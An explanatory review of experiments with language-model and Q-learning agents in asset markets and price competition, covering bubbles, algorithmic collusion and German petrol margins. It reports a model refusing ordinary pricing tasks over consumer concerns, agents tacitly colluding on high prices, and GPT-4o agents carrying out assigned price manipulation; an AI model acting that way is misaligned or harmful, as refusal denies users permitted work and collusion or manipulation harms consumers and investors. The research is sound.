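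Saxena and colleagues looked for signs of such knowledge in the agents' explanations and questioned the models directly. The word "laboratory" appeared 311 times in o3's 1,800 explanations, mostly in passages about maximising its earnings. When the researchers told the models that the experiment produced bubbles and asked how high prices went, most guesses were between 100 and 300, far below the actual peaks near 1000.

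Memorization of the human results cannot explain the main pattern. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had learned that people produced bubbles, yet kept the price near 60 in their own markets, while Qwen3-14B produced bubbles but showed no sign of having learned about the human ones. It is harder to rule out that a model forecasts 60 because it memorized 60 as the fundamental value, although a capable model can easily calculate this value by dividing the dividend of 3 by the interest rate of 0.05. The researchers could test this by changing the dividend and the interest rate so that the fundamental value was no longer 60.

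Recognition matters more when a language model is meant to stand in for people. Saxena and colleagues consider Qwen3-14B a better substitute for human participants than o3, because o3 might be reproducing its training data. Experiments with historical prices have a similar problem. In *Generative Agents and Expectations*, Gusella and Vicario (2025) gave a language model information about the US stock market between 1990 and 2020 and asked how likely it was to adopt a fundamentalist or a trend-following strategy. Its answers were in line with economists' estimates of the shares of fundamentalists and trend followers in the same period. But the model's training data probably included a great deal about those decades, including when prices crashed.

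### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these markets with the strongest models of late 2026. If more capable models continue to keep prices closer to fundamental value, a market of only these models would probably stay at 60. The models that produced bubbles were in the middle of this group of 15 in capability, and newer small models may already be more capable than they were.

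A market that also contains weaker models, simple programs or people is harder to predict. A more capable model still has a reason to join a trend, and it gains more from joining if it predicts the others more accurately. In the example with straight-line extrapolation, having three of the six agents always forecast 60 would be just enough to make the waves die out. But while the price is far from 60, each of those three could earn more by following the others.

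## Language models trading in an auction market

The agents in Saxena and colleagues' markets only made forecasts, so they could push a price towards 1000 without spending anything. In an auction, traders need cash to buy and shares to sell, and someone who thinks the price is too high can profit by selling. Two studies put language models into nearly the same auction, where a share was always worth 14 units of cash. In one study the models mostly traded close to 14, while in the other the average price rose well above 14 and then fell back.

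### One price for all orders

In the double auctions described earlier, traders accept one another's offers one at a time, so trades within a period can happen at different prices. In a call auction, everyone submits orders at once and all trades happen at one price. Buyers state how many shares they want and the most they will pay, and sellers state how many they offer and the least they will accept.

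For every price that appears in an order, the computer counts the shares that traders would buy at that price and the shares that they would sell. The smaller number is the volume that could trade, and the computer chooses the price with the largest volume.

Suppose buyers want 2 shares at up to 17 each, 3 at up to 16, 4 at up to 15 and 5 at up to 13. Sellers offer 3 shares at 13 or more each, 2 at 14 or more, 3 at 15 or more, 2 at 16 or more and 4 at 17 or more.

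| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| 14 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 17 | 2 | 14 | 2 |

Everyone who trades does so at 15, including the buyers who would have paid 17 and the sellers who would have accepted 13. If the traders who bid 13 for five shares begin to expect a rise and bid 17 instead, ten shares can trade at 16, more than at any other price, so the price rises to 16. Expecting a rise can therefore cause one here too, but only if the buyers have enough money to pay the higher price.

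### Prices close to the share's value

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran the auction study mentioned in the previous section. Each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares. In every period, a share paid 0.4 or 1 with equal probability and cash earned 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters bought back all shares for 14 each. This price equals the average dividend (0.7) divided by the interest rate (0.05), so the fundamental value was 14 throughout. A buyer who paid 20 for a share would have to resell it for 20.30 one period later to do as well, on average, as holding cash. Traders could not borrow or sell shares they did not own.

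The researchers tested six models in three markets each, with 20 copies of the same model in every market. The agents wrote notes on their plans and insights, which they could read in the next round. For comparison, the researchers ran 19 markets with about 18 people each. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average squared gap between the price and 14.

| Traders | Average price | Typical error |
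|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.65 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 14.94 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.43 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 15.17 | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 18.17 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.48 | 5.1 |
| People | 31.31 | 20.7 |

When people traded, the price averaged more than twice the share's value and reached 102 in one market, whereas it never went above 22 in a market with only one language model. The conditions differed slightly, since people had 20 seconds to enter their orders and also chose between lotteries in each round, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

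Some models still produced small bubbles. Grok-2's price rose and crashed much as prices do in human markets. Mistral Large produced a smaller bubble, and its price fell below 14 in the final rounds. GPT-3.5's price rose steadily and never crashed. Gemini 1.5 Pro's agents instead sold the share for less than it was worth and later bid it back up. The two figures for GPT-3.5 are inconsistent, however. Its prices averaged 16.48 with a standard deviation of 0.92, which implies a typical error of about 2.6, not 5.1.

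Henning and colleagues also ran three mixed markets, with four agents from each model. The price stayed near 14 in two of them, and a bubble formed in the third. Mistral Large's agents ended with the most wealth, 690 units on average, and Grok-2's with the least, 669. An agent that never traded could expect to end with about 674, so trading made little difference to any model's average wealth.

Forecasting offered far larger rewards. Agents received 5 units for each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price, and each agent could make just over 100 forecasts that counted. If the price hardly moved, an agent could earn about 500 units from forecasting, whereas the most and least successful models in trading were 21 units apart.

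### Fourteen models and a bubble on average

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used the same dividends, interest rate, starting portfolios and final payment of 14. Its markets lasted 20 periods and had either 20 copies of one model or 12 copies each of two models. Averaged over all markets, the price rose above 14 in the early periods and then came back down, and trading was heaviest near the peak.

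The average combines very different markets. This table gives each model's typical error, calculated as before, in markets where it was the only model and in markets it shared with another model.

| Model | Alone | Shared market |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 1.6 |
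| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Grok 3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Cogito V2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | less than 0.1 | 1.4 |

Six models kept the price almost exactly at 14 in their own markets. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o Mini had the largest errors, together accounting for 62% of the total squared error of all 14 models. Even their errors are only about half as large as the error in Henning and colleagues' human markets.

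Llama 3.1 70B produced severe bubbles and Llama 3.3 70B produced almost none. An error of 0.2 is roughly what would result if the price were 14 in 19 periods and 15 in the other one. Both models come from Meta and have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the difference. Ouyang and Sui suggest that changes in architecture and instruction training caused it. Newer releases do not always have smaller errors, though, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error was somewhat larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

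Putting two models in the same market sometimes reduced mispricing. When DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o Mini traded together, mispricing was well below its level with GPT-4o Mini alone. In other pairings, it was about as large as with the more bubble-prone model alone.

The trading rules help explain why calm agents cannot always hold the price down. Twelve agents start with 48 shares and can't sell more than they own. The other twelve start with 1,200 units of cash, enough to buy all 48 shares at 25 each. Once the calm agents have sold all their shares, only agents willing to pay high prices own any, and they can keep trading with one another far above 14. If traders could borrow shares and sell them, the calm agents could go on selling.

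### What the agents expected

Ouyang and Sui asked every agent to forecast prices and then compared the forecasts with recent price changes. An extra 10% rise in the latest period raised the expected return by 3.9% over the next two periods and by 6.1% over the next ten. The agents therefore extrapolated from recent price changes, although they had been told the share's constant value.

Ouyang and Sui also argue that agents turn short-term trends into long-term ones, because the effect grows with the forecast horizon. But the ten-period effect is cumulative, and nearly two-thirds of it occurs in the first two periods. When Ouyang and Sui controlled for differences between rounds and between markets, the ten-period effect was slightly smaller than the five-period effect.

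The agents gave less weight to older price changes, which Ouyang and Sui compare to human memory. A simpler explanation is that the published prompt contained only the last three prices, and so only two price changes. Agents could get older information only from their own notes.

Another of the study's main findings is the disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Agents were about 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above their average purchase price. But Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of the four original shares at 14, so for an agent that had bought no others, a "gain" meant that the share was overpriced, which is a good reason to sell. The effect shrank but did not disappear when Ouyang and Sui accounted for the agents' forecasts.

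The agents also acted on their forecasts. Those expecting a return 10 percentage points higher were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to be net buyers. Ouyang and Sui contrast this with human investors, whose portfolios respond only weakly to their stated expectations. The agents may have responded more strongly partly because each wrote its forecasts and then its orders in the same answer. A surplus of buy orders tended to precede a price rise, as in the human markets of Williams and colleagues, so optimistic forecasts could help cause the rises that agents expected.

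### Why similar designs led to different conclusions

Henning and colleagues describe their agents as "textbook-rational", while Ouyang and Sui conclude that theirs reproduce human bubbles. Much of this disagreement comes from the standard of comparison. When a language model trades at 18, the price looks restrained compared with the human average of 31 but looks like a bubble compared with the fundamental value of 14.

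The results also depend on how a bubble is defined. In part of their analysis, Ouyang and Sui count every period with a price above 14. By that standard, GPT-4o's markets in Henning and colleagues' earlier study were in a bubble at least three-quarters of the time, although the price was usually only 15. The comparison between the two studies also depends on which average is used. The median squared error was only slightly higher among the later study's 14 models (5.9) than among Henning and colleagues' six (4.4), but the mean was much higher (25 versus 9) because a few of the later models had severe bubbles.

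The choice of models and averages cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies, because both used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and these models' typical errors were about six times as large in Ouyang and Sui's markets. The length of the markets explains little of this gap. Ten more periods with the price at exactly 14 would have reduced GPT-4o's typical error in Ouyang and Sui's markets only from 5.3 to 4.3.

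The larger errors in Ouyang and Sui's experiment are more puzzling given their more explicit prompt, which should have kept prices closer to 14. They told each agent that it was a "rational, profit-maximizing participant" and that the share was worth exactly 14 at all times. Henning and colleagues gave agents the dividends, the interest rate and the final payment of 14, and left them to work out the share's value before the end. They did warn that agents might lose money on shares bought for more than 14 near the end, and that other traders might not always make the best decisions.

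Memory is a more promising explanation. Both groups of agents could read their own notes, but Henning and colleagues also showed agents their past forecasts beside past prices, so the agents could see when they had been too optimistic. Ouyang and Sui's agents saw a short price history and their latest trades. In the forecasting markets described earlier, prices also converged only when GPT-4 could see several of its previous answers.

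Henning and colleagues also gave agents a minimum and maximum order price in each round. For human participants, this range was 20% on either side of the last price. Ouyang and Sui's published instructions required only that the price be positive, so a few extreme orders could have moved prices further in their markets.

Different releases of the same model may also have contributed, as may chance, because Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model. To find the cause, researchers would have to change the prompt, the memory and the price limits one at a time while keeping the model fixed.

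### Instructions that enlarge or shrink bubbles

Ouyang and Sui deliberately changed one part of the prompt. They listed 20 kinds of reasoning that economists have linked to bubbles and, for each, wrote one instruction to encourage it and another to discourage it. Every agent in a market received the same instruction.

They describe the results as scores for how strongly agents used each kind of reasoning. But those scores run only from 0 to 1, and the reported figures lie between 14 and 23, so the figures are almost certainly average prices. If so, the average price without any added instruction was 16.96. The table shows six of the 20 pairs.

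| Kind of reasoning | Average price when encouraged | Average price when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that "this time is different" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following price trends instead of news | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying in order to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating instead of using fundamental value | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Following the crowd | 17.06 | 16.46 |
| Fearing losses more than valuing gains | 14.09 | 16.80 |

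Encouraging the belief that this time is different nearly tripled overpricing, from 2.96 to 8.53 units. Discouraging extrapolation cut overpricing by three-quarters. Encouraging extrapolation also seemed to have a large effect, but the results varied so much that it could be due to chance.

Most instructions had little effect. Only four of the 20 that encouraged a kind of reasoning raised the price by more than twice the standard error, and eight of the 20 that discouraged one lowered it by that much. Fear of losses had the opposite effect from most other kinds of reasoning. Encouraging it brought the price almost exactly to 14, probably because a buyer who pays more than 14 and holds the share to the end loses money on the final payment. An instruction can therefore reduce a bubble by adding a bias as well as by removing one.

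Ouyang and Sui also used a DeepSeek model to score the agents' notes from 0 to 1 for the same 20 kinds of reasoning. Talk of reselling at a higher price scored about 0.21 higher when the share was overpriced, and trend-following about 0.18 higher. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with instructions, because the DeepSeek model also received recent returns and the price relative to fundamental value. Some of the increase in scores may come from that information rather than from the notes.

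Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators require stabilising instructions in commercial trading agents. Their experiment supports this only for markets where every agent receives the instruction. A firm that left it out might profit from a trend, and its agents might still push the price up. Their example of a discouraging instruction also directs agents towards the constant fundamental value, which nobody knows for a real share.

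### Agents with assigned roles

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, gave GPT-4o agents different trading strategies. The agents included value investors, momentum traders (who follow trends), and market makers, who were meant to offer to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it. Unfilled orders could remain in the order book for later rounds, unlike in a call auction.

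Lopez-Lira tested whether agents followed their roles by varying the price from 0.1 to 3.5 times fundamental value and recording their decisions. Value investors tended to buy when the price was below fundamental value and sell when it was above, while momentum traders responded more to recent price trends. Agents kept to their assigned strategies even when these lost money. Lopez-Lira wrote in slides from November 2025 that "LLMs do not care about money, unless instructed to do so".

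The optimistic traders show how such an instruction can lead to losses. The share paid $2.40 or $0.40 with equal probability, an average of $1.40, and the interest rate was 5%, so its value was $1.40/0.05 = $28. Lopez-Lira told the optimists that the chance of the high dividend was 80% to 90%, which would make the share worth $40 to $44. An optimist who pays $40 earns an average of $1.40 per round, while the same money in cash would earn $2.

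Two markets with eight agents each had the same mix of roles but different starting prices. When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28. When it started at $56, it was still far above $28 after 15 rounds. Lopez-Lira concludes that the agents were better at correcting prices that were too low than prices that were too high.

The roles could have caused this difference. The markets included two optimists, who had a reason to buy above $28, but no pessimists with instructions to undervalue the share. Two market makers had instructions to place their orders within 1% to 3% of the current price, which tends to keep the price where it is. The agents also could not sell borrowed shares. Overpricing does not always persist in this simulation. In another market that started at $56, which Lopez-Lira uses to illustrate the prompts, the price fell to $28 in the first round.

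A later simulation added public messages. Two agents played influencers trying to manipulate the price, and four played followers open to social influence. The influencers praised the share, the followers repeated the message and bought, and by round 2 the price had risen from $28 to $30.80. The influencers then called the share overvalued, and the price fell. Value investors had sold to the followers near the peak. This shows that GPT-4o can carry out a simple manipulation when assigned one, but not whether it would try without such a role.

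### The model's tendencies and its instructions

Ouyang and Sui's comparison of 14 models is good evidence that models have tendencies of their own. All the agents received the same instructions, including the fundamental value, but their typical errors ranged from almost zero to more than 10. Models have also shown such tendencies in tests outside markets. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models extrapolate past returns too strongly, even though the returns of individual shares tend to reverse, and that this bias is difficult to eliminate.

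Instructions can nevertheless change the result by a similar amount. The average price ranged from about 14 to more than 22 depending on which sentences Ouyang and Sui added to the instructions. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) similarly found that language models follow other investors less than people do, but that instructions can make them follow. A study of agents with assigned roles therefore cannot show how the same model would trade with only a general goal, such as maximising its final wealth.

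Even a general goal does not guarantee profitable behaviour. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes simulated markets in which sellers know more than their customers. Sellers told to value overall efficiency often accepted losses, although they could have stayed out and earned zero. They may have been following their instructions, but obedience cannot explain why, in some markets, customers told to pursue their own interest kept buying when they would have earned more by staying out.

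*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) let language model agents switch between trading styles during year-long simulations. Their switches only partly matched theories of human behaviour, such as the idea that investors keep their current style after a loss.

Models also differ widely when they trade ordinary goods rather than shares. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that behaviour in double auctions varied both between model families and between buyers and sellers. It also cites a 2024 experiment by Jia and Yuan in which prices did not converge to the competitive equilibrium. Gode and Sunder's random programs came close to that equilibrium in their auction because they could not trade at a loss. Adding the same restriction to language-model traders would show whether loss-making orders keep their prices from converging.

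## Q-learning price-setters and German petrol stations

Shops and petrol stations post prices, and each can gain by undercutting its neighbour. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that two simple learning programs can end up with high prices in this situation, even though they cannot communicate and nobody tells them to collude. Other economists doubt that the programs learned to collude and argue that they only failed to learn to compete. In real markets, margins at competing German petrol stations rose after the stations apparently adopted pricing software.

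### Updating one estimate

Each entry in a Q-learning seller's table, written Q, estimates the total discounted profit from charging a given price in a given situation and the best-looking price in every later period. After each period, the seller revises only the estimate for the price it has just charged:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + d × highest Q in s′]

The seller was in situation s and charged price p, and s′ is the situation that followed. As before, d is the value today of one unit of profit tomorrow. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

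den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, study a small version of the market in which each of two sellers has only two prices to choose from. The one-shot price is 1.47, and 1.93 is the monopoly price, which gives the two sellers the highest joint profit. Each unit costs 1 to make. The table shows one seller's profit per period.

| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.93 |
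|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.2229 | 0.3679 |
| Seller charges 1.93 | 0.1180 | 0.3375 |

The starting estimates assume that the rival always picks its price at random. Charging 1.47 then earns 0.2954 per period on average. With d = 0.95, this is worth 0.2954/0.05 = 5.908 in total, compared with 4.555 for charging 1.93.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.93 in the last period and, by chance, both charge it again. With α = 0.15, the seller's new estimate for 1.93 in this situation is:

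0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908) = 4.764

The estimate has risen but is still well below 5.908, so the seller still prefers 1.47. If nothing else changed, the same event would have to happen 22 times before the estimate for 1.93 passed 5.908. But while the rival picks at random, it charges 1.47 half the time, and the estimate for 1.93 would settle around 5.84, just short of 5.908. The seller can come to prefer 1.93 only if the rival also charges it often.

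### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano and colleagues used the same costs and demand, with two somewhat different products, but allowed 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. As in the standard set-up, each seller remembers only the last pair of prices, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations.

A seller sometimes picks a price at random, to learn about prices that currently look bad. In the main simulations, the probability of a random price in period t is e^(−0.000004t), which is 100% at the start, 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Random choices alone update each estimate about 20 times on average.

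Calvano and colleagues stopped a session when neither seller's preferred price in any of the 225 situations had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached this point, but they took between about 400,000 and several million periods, depending on how long the sellers explored. With settings in the middle of the range, the average was 850,000 periods, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes.

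To measure the outcome, they defined a profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − one-shot profit) / (monopoly profit − one-shot profit)

The profit gain is 0 if the sellers earn the one-shot equilibrium profit (0.223 each) and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit (0.338 each). In almost a fifth of the sessions where both sellers settled on the same price, that price was 1.78. Each seller then earns 0.323, so the profit gain is (0.323 − 0.223)/(0.338 − 0.223) = 0.87. The gain is this high even though the price is only about two-thirds of the way from the one-shot to the monopoly level, because profits change little near the monopoly price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* applies the same index to language models.

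Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions for each, and the average profit gain was always between 70% and 90%. They then took one combination and changed the market:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71% |
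| Demand varies strongly at random | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One of two sellers enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Two sellers with d = 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 16% |

The results for three and four sellers are striking because early laboratory experiments rarely found tacit collusion among three people and almost never among four, although some later experiments did.

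Theory predicts competitive prices when d is low, so the last row is evidence that the high prices depend on what sellers expect to happen later. Sellers without memory, which cannot respond to a rival's price cut, also earned only slightly more than the one-shot profit. The 16% figure may overstate the gain at d = 0.35, because the one-shot price is not among the 15 available prices. Sellers that charged the next price up would already gain about 12%.

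### Forcing one seller to cut its price

Calvano and colleagues used the forced price cut described earlier to check whether the threat of punishment kept prices up. They imposed the cut after the sellers had settled, then let both sellers follow their learned strategies again.

Suppose both sellers had been charging 1.78 and one is forced to cut its price to 1.58 for one period. Its profit rises from 0.323 to 0.355. In the next period, the rival lowers its price by about 13%, to 1.54 on average. The first seller, now free to choose, charges about 1.55 instead of returning to 1.78, and both earn only about 0.25. Prices then rise gradually, and in most cases they return to their old level after five to seven periods. Over the whole episode, the price cut reduces the first seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4%.

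The size of the cut makes little difference to the rival's response. Even when the forced price is 1.74, only slightly below 1.78, both sellers drop to about 1.55 in the next period. If prices were merely drifting back to their resting point, they would not first move further away from it.

More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable, compared with 36% in Frick's simulations of a newer learning method. Calvano and colleagues calculated the best response to each rival's final strategy. In about half of the sessions, both sellers were playing it in the situations that actually arose. Across all sessions, switching to the best response would have raised a seller's profits by only 0.2% on average. However, the sellers rarely had the best response for all 225 situations, so the threats behind their high prices were often not quite credible in the strict game-theoretic sense.

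### Whether the sellers had learned to collude

den Boer and colleagues argue that such a price war does not prove collusion. Their two-price market is small enough to check every strategy. A strategy only has to specify a price for each of four situations, so there are 16 strategies per seller, and the researchers could calculate which pairs are equilibria.

They found three. In one, both sellers always charge 1.47. In another, they charge 1.93 only if both did so last time, so a single price cut ends the high prices for good. In the third, which game theorists call win-stay, lose-shift, they charge 1.93 if both charged the same price last time and 1.47 otherwise. A price cut then leads to one period of low prices, after which both return to 1.93.

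In 1,000 simulations, 41% of the pairs ended in win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% in the equilibrium without forgiveness and 3.6% in the low-price equilibrium. The other 53% were not in any equilibrium. Both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so much of the high pricing did not come from equilibrium strategies.

den Boer and colleagues also give an example of two strategies that pass the test of the forced price cut without being an equilibrium:

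| Last period's prices | Seller A charges | Seller B charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| Only A low | Low | Low |
| Only B low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

If the researchers force A to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, and A loses money. This looks like a punishment. But if B cuts its price, A doesn't respond. B earns 0.3679 for one period and then 0.3375 again, so it could profit by undercutting A repeatedly.

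This example shows that researchers should test both sellers, but such one-sided pairs were probably uncommon in the market with 15 prices. The two sellers start out identical, so in a one-sided pair a forced cut would fall about half the time on the seller whose cuts go unpunished. If more than 95% of cuts were unprofitable, such pairs can make up at most about a tenth of the sessions. Den Boer and colleagues claim only that the published evidence is insufficient, not that most of the high prices in the larger market arose without collusive strategies.

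### Slow learning and the choice of prices

Their objection about time is harder to answer. With d = 0.95, a firm's earnings after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of the total discounted value. The sellers take hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and they choose more than 164 of their first 165 prices at random.

Random pricing is profitable in this market because most of the 15 available prices, which average 1.70, are above the one-shot price. Two sellers that pick at random have a profit gain of about 50% before they have learned anything. If the available prices were spread evenly around the one-shot price, random pricing would earn over a fifth less than the one-shot profit. Almost all of the gain in discounted profits, which the sellers are supposed to maximise, therefore comes from the researchers' choice of prices.

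A d of 0.95 is very low for a firm that changes its prices every few minutes, so one could argue that real firms care about profits much further in the future. When den Boer and colleagues tested this by raising d towards 1, the share of sessions in the two-price market that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell to zero. Calvano and colleagues had also noted that Q-learning works badly when d is very close to 1.

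Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that learning takes too long, but give several reasons why this may matter less in practice. The sellers start to raise profits long before they settle, even compared with sellers that charge the one-shot price whenever they are not exploring. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation before using them. To see whether such training would carry over, they paired each trained seller with a trained rival it had not faced before and switched off exploration. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the sellers had learned worked only with their original partner. But the gain then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original time.

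den Boer and colleagues reply that a firm cannot learn in a simulation how its real customers respond to prices. Faster methods may be a better answer, since language models can reach high prices within a few dozen periods, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes.

A firm would also need a reason to choose Q-learning. den Boer and colleagues tested it against Exp3, a standard method that needs no memory of the rival's prices and gradually favours prices that have earned well. They set d at 0.9999, which suits a firm that changes its price daily and faces an interest rate of 3.7% a year, and calculated the profit gain from discounted profits, starting in the first period. When both sellers used Q-learning, each had a profit gain of 49%. When one switched to Exp3, its gain rose to 62% and its rival's fell to 26%.

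The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that its two sellers use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, and that firms would probably need an explicit agreement to arrange this, which would already be illegal. Calvano and colleagues tested sellers with different costs, but they too leave open what happens when sellers use different kinds of algorithms. Results also change when sellers take turns. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), Q-learning sellers that did so reached collusive equilibria when only a few prices were available. With more prices, they increasingly ended up in uneven price cycles, though still above the competitive level.

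### Too little exploration

High prices could also persist because the sellers stop exploring too soon. Suppose a seller tries a low price mostly when its rival also charges a low price. It then lowers its estimate of how profitable that price is. If the rival later settles on a high price, undercutting would be profitable, but the seller no longer tries it and so never corrects the estimate.

Abada and Lambin (2020) suspected a similar mechanism in simulations of competing battery operators, whose programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) reports further evidence that too little exploration can produce high profits, and suggests that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder.

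In Calvano and colleagues' market, profit gains tended to be largest when the sellers explored extensively and changed their estimates slowly, although taking either too far lowered the gains. Sellers that explored more also played equilibrium strategies more often. Too little exploration therefore cannot easily explain the high prices in that market, but it may explain them in others.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes removed the problem of outdated estimates by changing what the sellers learn from. An ordinary Q-learning seller that charges 1.93 revises only its estimate for 1.93. In their alternative, the seller also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price. In the two-price market, it would calculate that 1.47 would have earned 0.3679 instead of 0.3375, and revise its estimate for 1.47. According to den Boer and colleagues, sellers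 that learned this way ended up charging competitive prices. But a real firm can do this only if it knows, or can estimate, how many customers it would have had at other prices.

In their reply, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and colleagues focus on sellers that learn only from the prices they charge. They note that such sellers can explore either at random or mechanically, and argue that those exploring at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Mechanical exploration can happen when a seller starts with far too high an estimate for every price. Each price it tries then does worse than estimated, so it moves on to the next. The reply does not contradict the finding that learning from untried prices restores competition. Together, the two results suggest that a firm's choice of software and the data it gives that software could determine whether prices end up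 high.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017. A public price-disclosure system lets stations and researchers follow petrol prices closely. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened to margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from the stations' behaviour. As Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two of the study's authors, explain, they looked for sudden changes in four things:

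- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly it responded to changes in the crude oil price
- how strongly it responded to local weather

For each of the four, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most clearly. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test. Some may have done so by coincidence, or because a new manager changed several habits at once. But coincidence would not explain why most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017, soon after the software became widely available.

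Comparing adopters with other stations could still be misleading, because a station might buy software in response to local market changes that could raise its margin anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. This method works only if the brand's decision affects margins through the software alone. If headquarters introduced the software together with a new pricing policy, the estimate would include the effect of both.

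Using this method, Assad and colleagues estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. They found no increase at stations without a local competitor. If the software only predicted demand better, it should have helped those stations too.

In markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise if only some of the stations adopted pricing algorithms. If all of them did, margins were almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. That would add about 3 cents to a margin of 8 cents per litre. The estimates were lower in a 2020 working paper, where Assad and colleagues put the average increase at 9% and the increase in two-station markets with two adopters at 28%. The pattern was the same in both versions, so it is more certain than the size of the effect.

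Margins also began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, Assad and colleagues reported in a 2021 draft. This delay fits the idea that the programs gradually learned to avoid price wars. If so, they learned much faster than the simulated Q-learning sellers, which needed at least 400,000 periods. Even a station that changes its price 20 times a day sets only 7,300 prices in a year. But commercial programs do not start from nothing. Clark and Ershov report that, according to the developers, the programs first train on past prices, sales and costs. The delay could also have a simpler cause, such as managers gradually changing the software's settings.

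In markets where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately with a cut of their own, but not more likely to follow a price increase. Quick responses make undercutting less profitable, as in the simulated price wars. But a programmer could produce the same pattern with a fixed rule such as "match any lower price nearby", without the software learning anything. In a simulation, researchers can force one seller to cut its price and then read the other's strategy, but nobody outside the firms can do this with real stations.

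The data also do not show which company's software each station uses. If neighbouring stations bought the same program, it could coordinate their prices through its design or by pooling their data, even if two independent programs would have competed. Clark and Ershov write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands. They recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software stations use, which would show whether margins rose more where neighbours used the same program.

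## Language models setting prices

A Q-learning seller may need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn to keep prices high, but a language model can suggest a plausible price in the first period. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two language models in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Within 300 periods, both were charging well above the one-shot price. Later studies tested whether this still happens when the sellers differ, as they probably would in a real market.

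### Two sellers running GPT-4

As in the previous section, each unit costs 1 to make, the one-shot price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Fish and colleagues told each agent its cost and asked it to maximise long-run profit. They did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its competitor was a computer program, and the two agents could not communicate. In every period, each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. It also wrote down plans and insights, which it could read in the next period.

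To choose a model, the researchers first tested each of five as the only seller in a market. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, and none of the others did. Claude 2.1 ended two of its three runs by refusing to set prices, once on the grounds that this could take advantage of consumers.

The main experiment compared two versions of the instructions, P1 and P2, in 21 markets each. P1 told agents to avoid actions "which undermine profitability". P2 encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and reminded agents that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

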